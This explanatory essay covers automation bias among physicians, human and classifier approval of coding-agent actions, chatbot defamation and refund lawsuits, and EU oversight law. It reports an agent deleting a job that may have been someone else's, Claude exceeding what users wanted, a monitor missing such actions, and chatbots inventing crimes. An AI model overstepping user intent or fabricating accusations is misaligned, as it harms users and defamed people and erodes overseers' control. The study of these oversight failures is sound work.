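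In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw answers from an AI assistant called CORA with its sources. They had to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer before giving their final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 of their initial wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

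When physicians had initially been right and CORA was wrong, those who thought no source supported CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the experimenters didn't assign these judgements at random, so physicians who were already half persuaded may have read the sources more generously.

Paying attention to the sources was still sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most physicians found a supporting source and on 66% of the rest. A cue that is usually right makes people more accurate overall, but more likely to err when it is misleading.

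Showing the AI's reasoning can also help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Seeing only a diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses, produced no significant improvement.

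Spitzer and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists spot errors. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, compared with 63% to 80% when the wrong diagnosis headed a list. But those who saw a bare diagnosis followed wrong ones only 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning didn't make people better at rejecting errors than no explanation did. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75% for the bare diagnosis, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

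The clearest success for a specific warning is in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 72 physicians trained in AI each diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice was wrong in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating supplied by three other language models.

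Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The light seems more likely to have helped, because it marked which cases to check, which a general accuracy figure can't do.

### How often wrong advice does harm

Some studies of real or realistic work report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. With AI support, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but appeared to make the errors larger. The AI's advice led them to correct a wrong judgement 29 times, so on this measure it did more harm than good.

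*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting wrong AI advice in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong only 120 times, so a low rate of harm can come mostly from a good model, with only modest help from the person checking it. If all 12 cases were among those 120 errors, about one wrong prediction in ten led to harm. That is a good result, and much better than the physicians managed with CORA's apparently well-sourced errors.

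Experience also helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Even the very experienced readers would have done much better in those cases without the suggestions.

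### Approving an agent's actions

Agents can act before anyone has read a finished result, so makers ask users to approve some actions in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to somebody else. A permission prompt gives the user a chance to notice such a mistake.

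Claude Code users approve nearly every action the agent asks permission to take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. This doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans are easier to understand than commands and there are far fewer of them, but people may often reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

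A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline similar to the one Mackworth found.

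The company has a commercial interest in showing that its replacement for prompts is better. The testers were also working on somebody else's project and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own code. But in the company's data on real users, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

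Experienced users more often approve an agent's actions in advance. The Decoder reported from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for people with 750 or more sessions. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be supervising more efficiently, by stepping in only when something looks wrong. But this means they have to watch the agent as it works, and they may miss a command that takes a second to run.

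The formula for checking helps explain why people stop reading prompts. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read a command carefully, and one command in 10,000 would destroy a day's work, or about 30,000 seconds. A reviewer who caught every such command would save an average of three seconds per prompt, which is less than the reading takes. At the testers' detection rate, the saving is under half a second. If the command would destroy a thousand days' work, careful reading would save much more time than it takes, even at that rate. A developer may therefore be sensible to ignore routine prompts, but can easily carry the habit over to the few that could do serious damage.

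### What makers have put in place of prompts

Anthropic now gives most of the job of approving agents' actions to another AI model. In Claude Code's "auto mode," a classifier reviews commands before they run and sorts them into safe and risky. If it blocks a command, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic released the mode as a preview on March 24, 2026, and to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it made the mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

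In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those 937 and blocked six that the classifier allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is just over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, and a person would have had to answer every prompt to achieve it.

The classifier did worse on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who reads every command may be worse off with it.

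Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their mode, and those in auto mode may have been doing different work.

These results are in tension with Anthropic's guidance for its Cowork agent, which leaves users responsible for everything the agent does. Clicking "approve" records a user's consent, but the record looks the same whether or not the user understood the command. Anthropic now has evidence that people catch about one in seven clearly dangerous commands when asked to approve them. To its credit, it has responded by changing the product instead of telling people to read more carefully.

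### More code than anyone can read

Claude Code can edit files within a project without consulting the classifier, because developers can review and undo those changes later. Developers therefore check the finished code instead of each command. This is better because they can review at their own pace, but only if they have enough time for the amount of code.

Citing Anthropic's securities filing, Infobae reported in October 2026, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, that each of the company's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent half an hour a day reviewing one colleague's code. At the same pace, reviewing that colleague's daily output would now take more than 22 hours. If the reviewer still had only half an hour, a passage that used to get a minute of review would get about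 1.3 seconds.

Lines of code are a crude measure of how much there is to review. Some of the growth may be tests or repetitive code that needs little scrutiny, and reviewers can use AI to find problems. Anthropic is also an extreme case. Among its business customers, people who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (batches of changes that developers propose for a project), though they may already have been more productive. A 25% increase would turn half an hour of review into about 38 minutes, which is manageable.

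Even so, no plausible improvement in reading speed makes up for a factor of 45. An engineer at Anthropic who must answer for all of this code can read only a small part of it closely. The formula suggests starting with changes that could do expensive damage and that a person has a real chance of understanding, such as a change to who can open customers' records. For most of the rest, the engineer has to rely on automated tests and other models.

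## What chatbot disclaimers do in court

If someone sues over a chatbot's wrong answer, the maker can point to three kinds of text. One is the notice beside the chat box, such as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it". Another is a warning inside the conversation, for instance that the chatbot can't open the document the user asked about. The third is the contract, such as OpenAI's terms of use, which said that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" and should not rely on it as their only source of facts (quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy*, 2025).

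The contract can bind only people who accepted it. It may limit what they can recover or require private arbitration of disputes. A notice or warning creates no obligation, but a court can treat it as evidence of how a reader would have understood the answer and how much care the maker took.

Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime has usually not agreed to its terms, unless they also use the service, much as a pedestrian hit by a car had no chance to read its manual. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because Bing's AI summary had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. A court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024, according to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The reason was presumably that Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms as a customer.

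### The accusation against Mark Walters

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted in parts of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. When he gave it a link to the whole document, ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and couldn't read documents. Riehl tried the link twice more and eventually got a summary, according to which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

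The real complaint contained no such accusation. When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT answered that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the foundation had sued. Riehl had other reasons for doubt, since he sat on the foundation's board, had a copy of the complaint and had seen ChatGPT invent things before. Within about 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false.

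Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia court. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three separate grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes them at length.

First, Cason held that ChatGPT's summary did not state "actual facts" about Walters, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed it without checking.

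Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done. He argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself, because OpenAI knew it would invent things. Cason replied that this argument would make the company liable for every error, however hard it tried to prevent errors. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", which means OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known what output Riehl would receive.

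Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he had not asked for a retraction, which he needed to do before seeking punitive damages.

### What the disclaimers contributed

The disclaimers mattered less than another law firm's note suggests. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result to the disclaimers and to Riehl's admission that he had not believed the output.

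| Ground | What warnings contributed | What else supported it |
|---|---|---|
| No statement of fact | OpenAI's general disclaimers, and ChatGPT's replies about the link and its cutoff date | Riehl's experience of ChatGPT, his copy of the complaint and his disbelief |
| No fault | Some evidence that OpenAI took care | Expert testimony about OpenAI's work to reduce errors, which Walters did not rebut, and the gaps in his own evidence |
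| No damages | Nothing | Walters's admission that he had lost nothing, and his failure to request a retraction |

OpenAI would have won without any disclaimers, because Walters's admission about damages was enough to end the case. It would probably have won on the first ground without them too. Riehl could learn from ChatGPT's replies that this particular summary could have no basis, which he could not have learned from a notice beside the chat box. He also had the real document to compare it with.

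Walters himself said he had suffered no loss, so the case is a poor test of whether disclaimers protect against liability.

AEI nevertheless defends the ruling as good policy, because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what they publish. AEI is right about journalists, because a newspaper that prints an invented accusation can do far more damage than a chatbot that shows it to one sceptical editor. The effect on AI companies depends on which part of the ruling later courts follow. Companies have a reason to prevent more errors if courts consider their efforts to do so, but if a disclaimer is enough, they have a reason to write one, which costs almost nothing.

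OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn relied on both kinds of effort and argued that the company leads the industry in reducing invented answers. One difficulty with that standard, raised on Eric Goldman's blog, is that OpenAI is large enough to set it and so will probably always meet it.

### Whether admitting possible error excuses an accusation

Walters had tried to persuade Cason that the disclaimers were irrelevant. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits not knowing whether a story is true but tells it anyway.

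The law professor Eugene Volokh had already made this argument more fully in *Large Libel Models*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Users who accept a disclaimer can at most give up their own right to sue, not the rights of the people a chatbot defames. A disclaimer also doesn't stop an accusation from being a statement of fact. A newspaper that calls John Smith a child molester can't avoid a libel suit by adding that the report might be inaccurate, and a general warning on the front page would help it even less.

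Volokh supports this with the law on rumours. People who repeat a damaging rumour are liable even if they call it a rumour and, under the Second Restatement of Torts, even if they say they don't believe it. Courts make some narrow exceptions, for instance when a person warns a friend that an employee may be a thief. They wouldn't need these exceptions if admitting doubt were a defence.

He accepts that a label can work if it presents a statement as fiction, but thinks chatbot makers won't use one because they market their products as reliable. Microsoft's old "entertainment purposes" clause for Copilot came close to such a label, but the same terms told users to check the output, which nobody needs to do with fiction.

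Volokh's argument and the first ground in *Walters* conflict less than they seem to. Cason considered one reader, who knew that ChatGPT had not seen the document it was supposedly summarising, and did not hold that a general notice stops every accusation from being read as fact. A newspaper's readers have no comparable knowledge about the story on John Smith.

A better reply to Volokh is that a newspaper's editors choose to print an accusation, while nobody at OpenAI sees an answer before the user does. But this is an argument about fault, so it would help OpenAI even if the company published no disclaimers. It also weakens once the victim has complained and the company knows what its chatbot is producing.

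A disclaimer's effect on readers also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people see a false accusation and a notice reduces the number who believe it from 8,000 to 7,500. If the notice also defeats the victim's claim, it is a liability shield, because it has prevented one-sixteenth of the harm and left the victim to bear the rest. Experiments have found that general disclaimers do little to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

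According to Inforrm, a media-law blog, courts may give disclaimers less weight as people come to trust AI more. In its view, Walters would have struggled in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to reputation. A statement that one person read and disbelieved is unlikely to cause such harm.

### Accusations that reach more people

By December 2025, most American AI defamation suits had ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). In several of the remaining cases, the facts are much less favourable to the maker than in *Walters*.

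| Case | False statement alleged | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | An activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| *ANI v. OpenAI*, in Delhi | A politician gave an interview to a news agency | OpenAI disputes the court's jurisdiction |
| *LTL LED v. Google* | Minnesota's attorney general had sued a solar company | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
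| *Starbuck v. Google* | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |

Unlike Walters, the solar company, which trades as Wolf River Electric, alleges that it lost business. It says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, reported the imaginary lawsuit. The company claims between $110 million and $210 million, although Quinn Emanuel puts the documented cancellations at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The links to sources beside the summary may have made it more convincing, but the company says the sources did not support it.

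Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had been complaining to Google about its chatbot since 2023. He alleges that Google's legal department received his letters of July 31 and August 12, 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly generated between August 14 and October 17, including claims that he had abused a minor and shot a man in the leg.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the statements, and that they also counted against actual malice. Judge Adams (2026) declined to decide either point. She had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Cason had ruled on *Walters* only after both sides had gathered that kind of evidence. Adams also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from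 *Walters*, does not require a reader to have believed the accusation.

This was a modest victory for Starbuck, because at this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Some of Starbuck's allegations look weak. He relies on Google's AI for the figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements about him, and for a confession that Google had deliberately biased it against him. The AI may well have made up the confession, as it made up crimes. The two letters are better evidence, if they identified the false statements and reached someone who could have stopped them.

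Starbuck had sued Meta earlier over similar problems. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he dropped that case as part of a settlement in which Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. Because the case settled, it can't show whether repeated complaints would have outweighed a disclaimer at trial.

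### Google's summaries in a Munich court

A German court has ruled more directly on the idea that readers know they should check AI output. When people typed the name of a Munich publisher into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies.

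In May 2026 the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and its subsidiary. It treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google's AI had drawn a connection that none of the linked pages made. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

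Google argued that users could check the overview against the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that it did not matter. People who publish a false statement are normally liable for it even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that readers can understand without the article. The judges added that nothing in the overview suggested it was unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

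The ruling differs less from *Walters* than the headlines suggest. The publishers wanted an interim order, not damages, and under German law they did not have to prove that Google was at fault. They had also complained to Google before going to court. The judges did not decide whether a clear warning in the overview itself would have changed the outcome. Google plans to appeal and describes the errors as "specific and narrow" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

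By the time of the ruling, a search for the publisher produced a different summary, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. That warning is much better than a general notice because it corrects the actual mistake. But Google could write it only after somebody had found the mistake and complained.

### An airline's refund policy

Users can bring claims of their own when they rely on a wrong answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, applied within a week and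 got no refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had negligently misled its customer. Rivers (2024) rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. He also saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

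A very careful customer might have clicked on the link. If three minutes of reading time is worth a dollar, and the mistake cost Moffatt about $650, the check was worth making if the chance of an error exceeded one in 650. But people reasonably expect an airline to know its own refund policy. Air Canada could also have corrected the chatbot once, while every bereaved customer would have had to spend three minutes checking it.

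Riehl had warnings, experience and a document he knew to be authoritative, while Moffatt had two statements from the same company and no way of knowing which was right. These differences mattered to both decisions. Rivers did not mention any disclaimer attached to the chatbot, so his decision leaves open whether one would have made relying on the answer unreasonable. It also leaves open whether a contract term could have protected the airline, because Air Canada referred to its conditions of carriage but failed to give the tribunal a copy.

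Some countries limit such terms by statute. In Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), two Singapore lawyers explain that businesses there can exclude liability for their own negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. They doubt that a bare disclaimer of responsibility for AI errors would qualify. They think a company has a better case if it gives customers links to the actual policy and passes risky questions to a person. Air Canada's chatbot did provide such a link, so a link alone may not be enough.

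### When the claim concerns the design

In defamation cases, courts consider what a statement meant to its readers, so a disclaimer is relevant almost by definition. A warning to check facts may have nothing to do with the harm in a product liability case, where the question is whether the maker should have built the chatbot differently.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She argued that the company's Character.AI app, which lets people talk to fictional companions, was a defectively designed product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the case to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design rather than claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

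Character.AI displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. This is close to the fiction label that Volokh thought might defeat a libel claim, but it was a weak answer to Garcia because she was not complaining that her son had believed a false fact. Readers and filmgoers become attached to characters they know are invented, and a teenager can become dependent on one. The relevant safeguards would be age checks, limits on use and a reliable response to signs of distress.

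The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. In its answer, OpenAI blamed what it called his misuse of ChatGPT. It cited its terms, which barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred everyone from evading its safeguards. It also cited the clause against relying on output as a sole source of truth.

The clause about truth has little to do with a user in crisis. The age rule is more relevant, but a maker that knows teenagers use its product can foresee that many will ignore the rule, and American courts give less weight to misuse that a maker could foresee. The rule against evading safeguards gives OpenAI its best argument, because a user who deliberately defeats a protection resembles Wilson Hood, who lost his case after unscrewing the guards from his saw. That argument would be weaker if a teenager could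 defeat the safeguard by rephrasing a question, since the safeguard itself would then look more like a defect.

OpenAI also stated that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages were far more specific than a notice beside the chat box, and they are some evidence that the company tried to prevent harm. But they could also suggest that OpenAI had reason to know its warnings weren't working, which would count against it, as George McGee's 23 Autopilot lockouts counted against Tesla.

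### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have shown much less sympathy to lawyers who fail to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had relied on ChatGPT's own answer that a case was real. The judge also objected that the lawyers had stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed. Business Times reports that in September 2025 Singapore's High Court sanctioned a lawyer for the same kind of mistake and called the failure to verify "improper, unreasonable and negligent".

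These rulings don't depend on a chatbot's disclaimer. American lawyers have long owed courts a duty to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports any filing they sign. A lawyer would have to check the citations even if OpenAI promised they were all correct.

Lawyers can fairly carry the duty to check their citations, probably because they can finish the job. The duty's age doesn't explain it, since drivers also had a duty to watch the road long before anyone sold them Autopilot. At three minutes per search, a lawyer can find out within an hour whether all 20 cases cited in a brief exist. Reading them to see whether they support the argument takes longer, but the lawyer can finish that too. The lawyer also has access to the right databases, charges the client for the work and chooses when to file.

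The two Singapore lawyers try to extend this duty to companies. They argue that if a lawyer is negligent for trusting AI without checking it, so is a bank whose chatbot misleads customers with unverified statements. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't read every answer before a customer sees it. But it can test the chatbot on customers' most common questions and restrict its answers about fees and refunds. The bank can also tell far more easily than the customer when an answer about its policies is wrong.

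### How far the comparison with driving goes

Neither a chatbot notice nor a car's supervision warning identifies the next error, and in both cases a design change may prevent harm that the warning doesn't. The Munich judges thought Google could at least have compared its summary with the source pages, a check that doesn't depend on the reader.

The comparison is weaker on timing, since nothing bad happened in the 90 minutes or so before Riehl established that the accusation was false. The harm also comes about differently, because a false accusation damages someone's reputation mainly when people believe it. A warning that makes readers disbelieve the accusation therefore prevents the injury, whereas a driver's doubts about the software protect a pedestrian only if the driver also brakes in time. Courts thus have more reason to give weight to a disclaimer in a defamation case than in a crash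 case, but only if the people who read the accusation saw the disclaimer and took it seriously. Google will need evidence of that to rely on its warnings in its defense against Starbuck.

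## How European and British law divides oversight among makers, deployers and users

American judges have mostly decided case by case how much legal weight to give a warning. Legislators in the European Union and Britain have settled some of these questions by statute. EU lawmakers have limited how far a warning protects a maker from liability when its product injures someone, and have set out what companies must do before they ask a person to oversee certain AI systems. The British Parliament has decided that people in the driver's seat should not have to monitor a car that the government has authorised to drive itself.

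### What a warning is worth under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces compensation rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

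Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so it isn't clear how courts will treat a chatbot's answer, which is information that a product has generated. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. A developer could be liable if its agent deletes a family's photographs, but not if it wipes a company's database. Purely financial losses don't count, so Jake Moffatt couldn't have used the directive to recover his air fare.

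A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test. Courts must consider the product's instructions and labelling and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to recital 31, an explanatory passage that guides courts without binding them, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". Under the same recital, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a person losing concentration while using a machine.

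That example fits supervision warnings very well, but makers still have an argument under the recital. A court has to decide whether the product is "otherwise defective", and a carmaker can argue that the public is entitled to expect the car to be safe only with an attentive driver, since every buyer learns that it needs one. The best reply is that a maker who can foresee that drivers' attention will wander has to design the car for inattentive drivers.

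Drivers who use their phones may get less help. Under recital 46, foreseeable use includes use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Reading a phone at the wheel is predictable but generally illegal. A European court could therefore draw a distinction similar to Judge Wilkinson's in the Ryobi saw case, between lapses of attention and clear violations of a rule.

### Contracts, fault and evidence

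Under Article 15 of the directive, a maker can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so a cap like the $100 in OpenAI's terms would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

Article 13 matters more for supervision warnings. Under it, the victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate what the maker owes, but a third party's fault can't. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation. If a court applying the directive had found the car defective, the victims could have claimed the whole amount from Tesla, which would then have had to try to recover the driver's share from him. (European courts would probably have awarded much smaller sums.) A maker therefore can't reduce what it owes a bystander by showing that the driver ignored a warning, but it can use the warning against an injured driver as evidence that the driver was negligent.

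The directive also makes defects easier for claimants to prove. If a maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the maker can rebut this. Under that rule, Tesla's denial that it had certain crash data in *Benavides* could have damaged its case much more. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

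Makers keep some defences. In most countries they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The later release of a better product does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a carmaker can add a cabin camera without conceding that its earlier cars needed one. But makers remain responsible for defects that their own software updates introduce, which might include the loss of a chime from an important alert.

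### Late national laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by December 9, 2026, but many were going to be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey the law firm Reed Smith published less than four months before the deadline, sorted the 27 states as follows.

| Progress | States |
|---|---|
| Finished | 3 (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
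| First steps taken | 7, including France and Ireland |
| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain) |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to finish in the autumn, so the first group has probably grown. The delay matters to victims because a person normally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

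Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by December 9, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps a law based on the 1985 rules.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI under national fault rules, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gaps the withdrawal left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

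### Designing for oversight and staffing it

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets oversight duties that apply before anything goes wrong. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page says include safety components in critical infrastructure, software that sorts job applications and tools for credit scoring.

The provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

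The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its work, must appoint the people who oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the authorities if following the instructions may create a serious risk. This divides responsibility more realistically than most supervision warnings do. A company that appoints an overseer without the authority to stop the system has broken the law, even if it repeatedly told that person to be careful.

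The two articles leave out many people who supervise AI systems. Ordinary chatbots and coding agents are usually not high-risk, and someone who uses AI for private purposes isn't a deployer. Most of the act also doesn't apply directly to cars approved under EU vehicle law, so Article 14 doesn't cover Tesla's FSD. The Commission must still take the act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

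The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies would use to comply. By October the bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

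### Who answers for automation bias

The lawyers Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it is wrong to place the duty on the provider, or at least on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls the overseer's workload, shifts, training and working conditions, which also affect how much people over-rely on a machine. Yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias.

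They suggest reading the articles together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control. This seems right, because otherwise "necessary support" in Article 26 would have little to do with the main reason overseers need support.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty to enable awareness as a duty to send a notice. That would turn Article 14 into another supervision warning. The evidence on such notices is discouraging, since even 20 hours of training did not protect physicians from wrong advice. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*, so a provider should have to show that its measures work.

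It would be hard to prove that an overseer had failed. Suppose that an overseer in good conditions misses 20% of a system's errors, and one who relies on the system too much misses 50%. The second is only 2.5 times as likely to miss any given error, so a single miss proves little. Five misses in a row would be nearly 100 times as likely, but a system that rarely fails might take years to produce five errors. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who review the conditions of oversight, for instance by using time stamps to check whether an overseer approved decisions too quickly. Deployers could get better evidence by planting errors, as Anthropic did when it showed its testers dangerous commands.

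People may also disagree about what counts as an error. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. The employer's overseer might still think the selection fair, since one more woman would have closed the gap. A court applying discrimination law might use neither standard.

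The act also leaves a gap by letting providers decide for themselves that certain systems aren't high-risk, for example because a person properly reviews the output before it can affect an earlier human assessment. Article 14 then doesn't apply, although automation bias could make that review worthless. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to consider the bias before claiming the exemption. They also want the technical standards to refer to current research, which is still possible because most of the standards are unfinished.

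### Ben Green's objection and some replies

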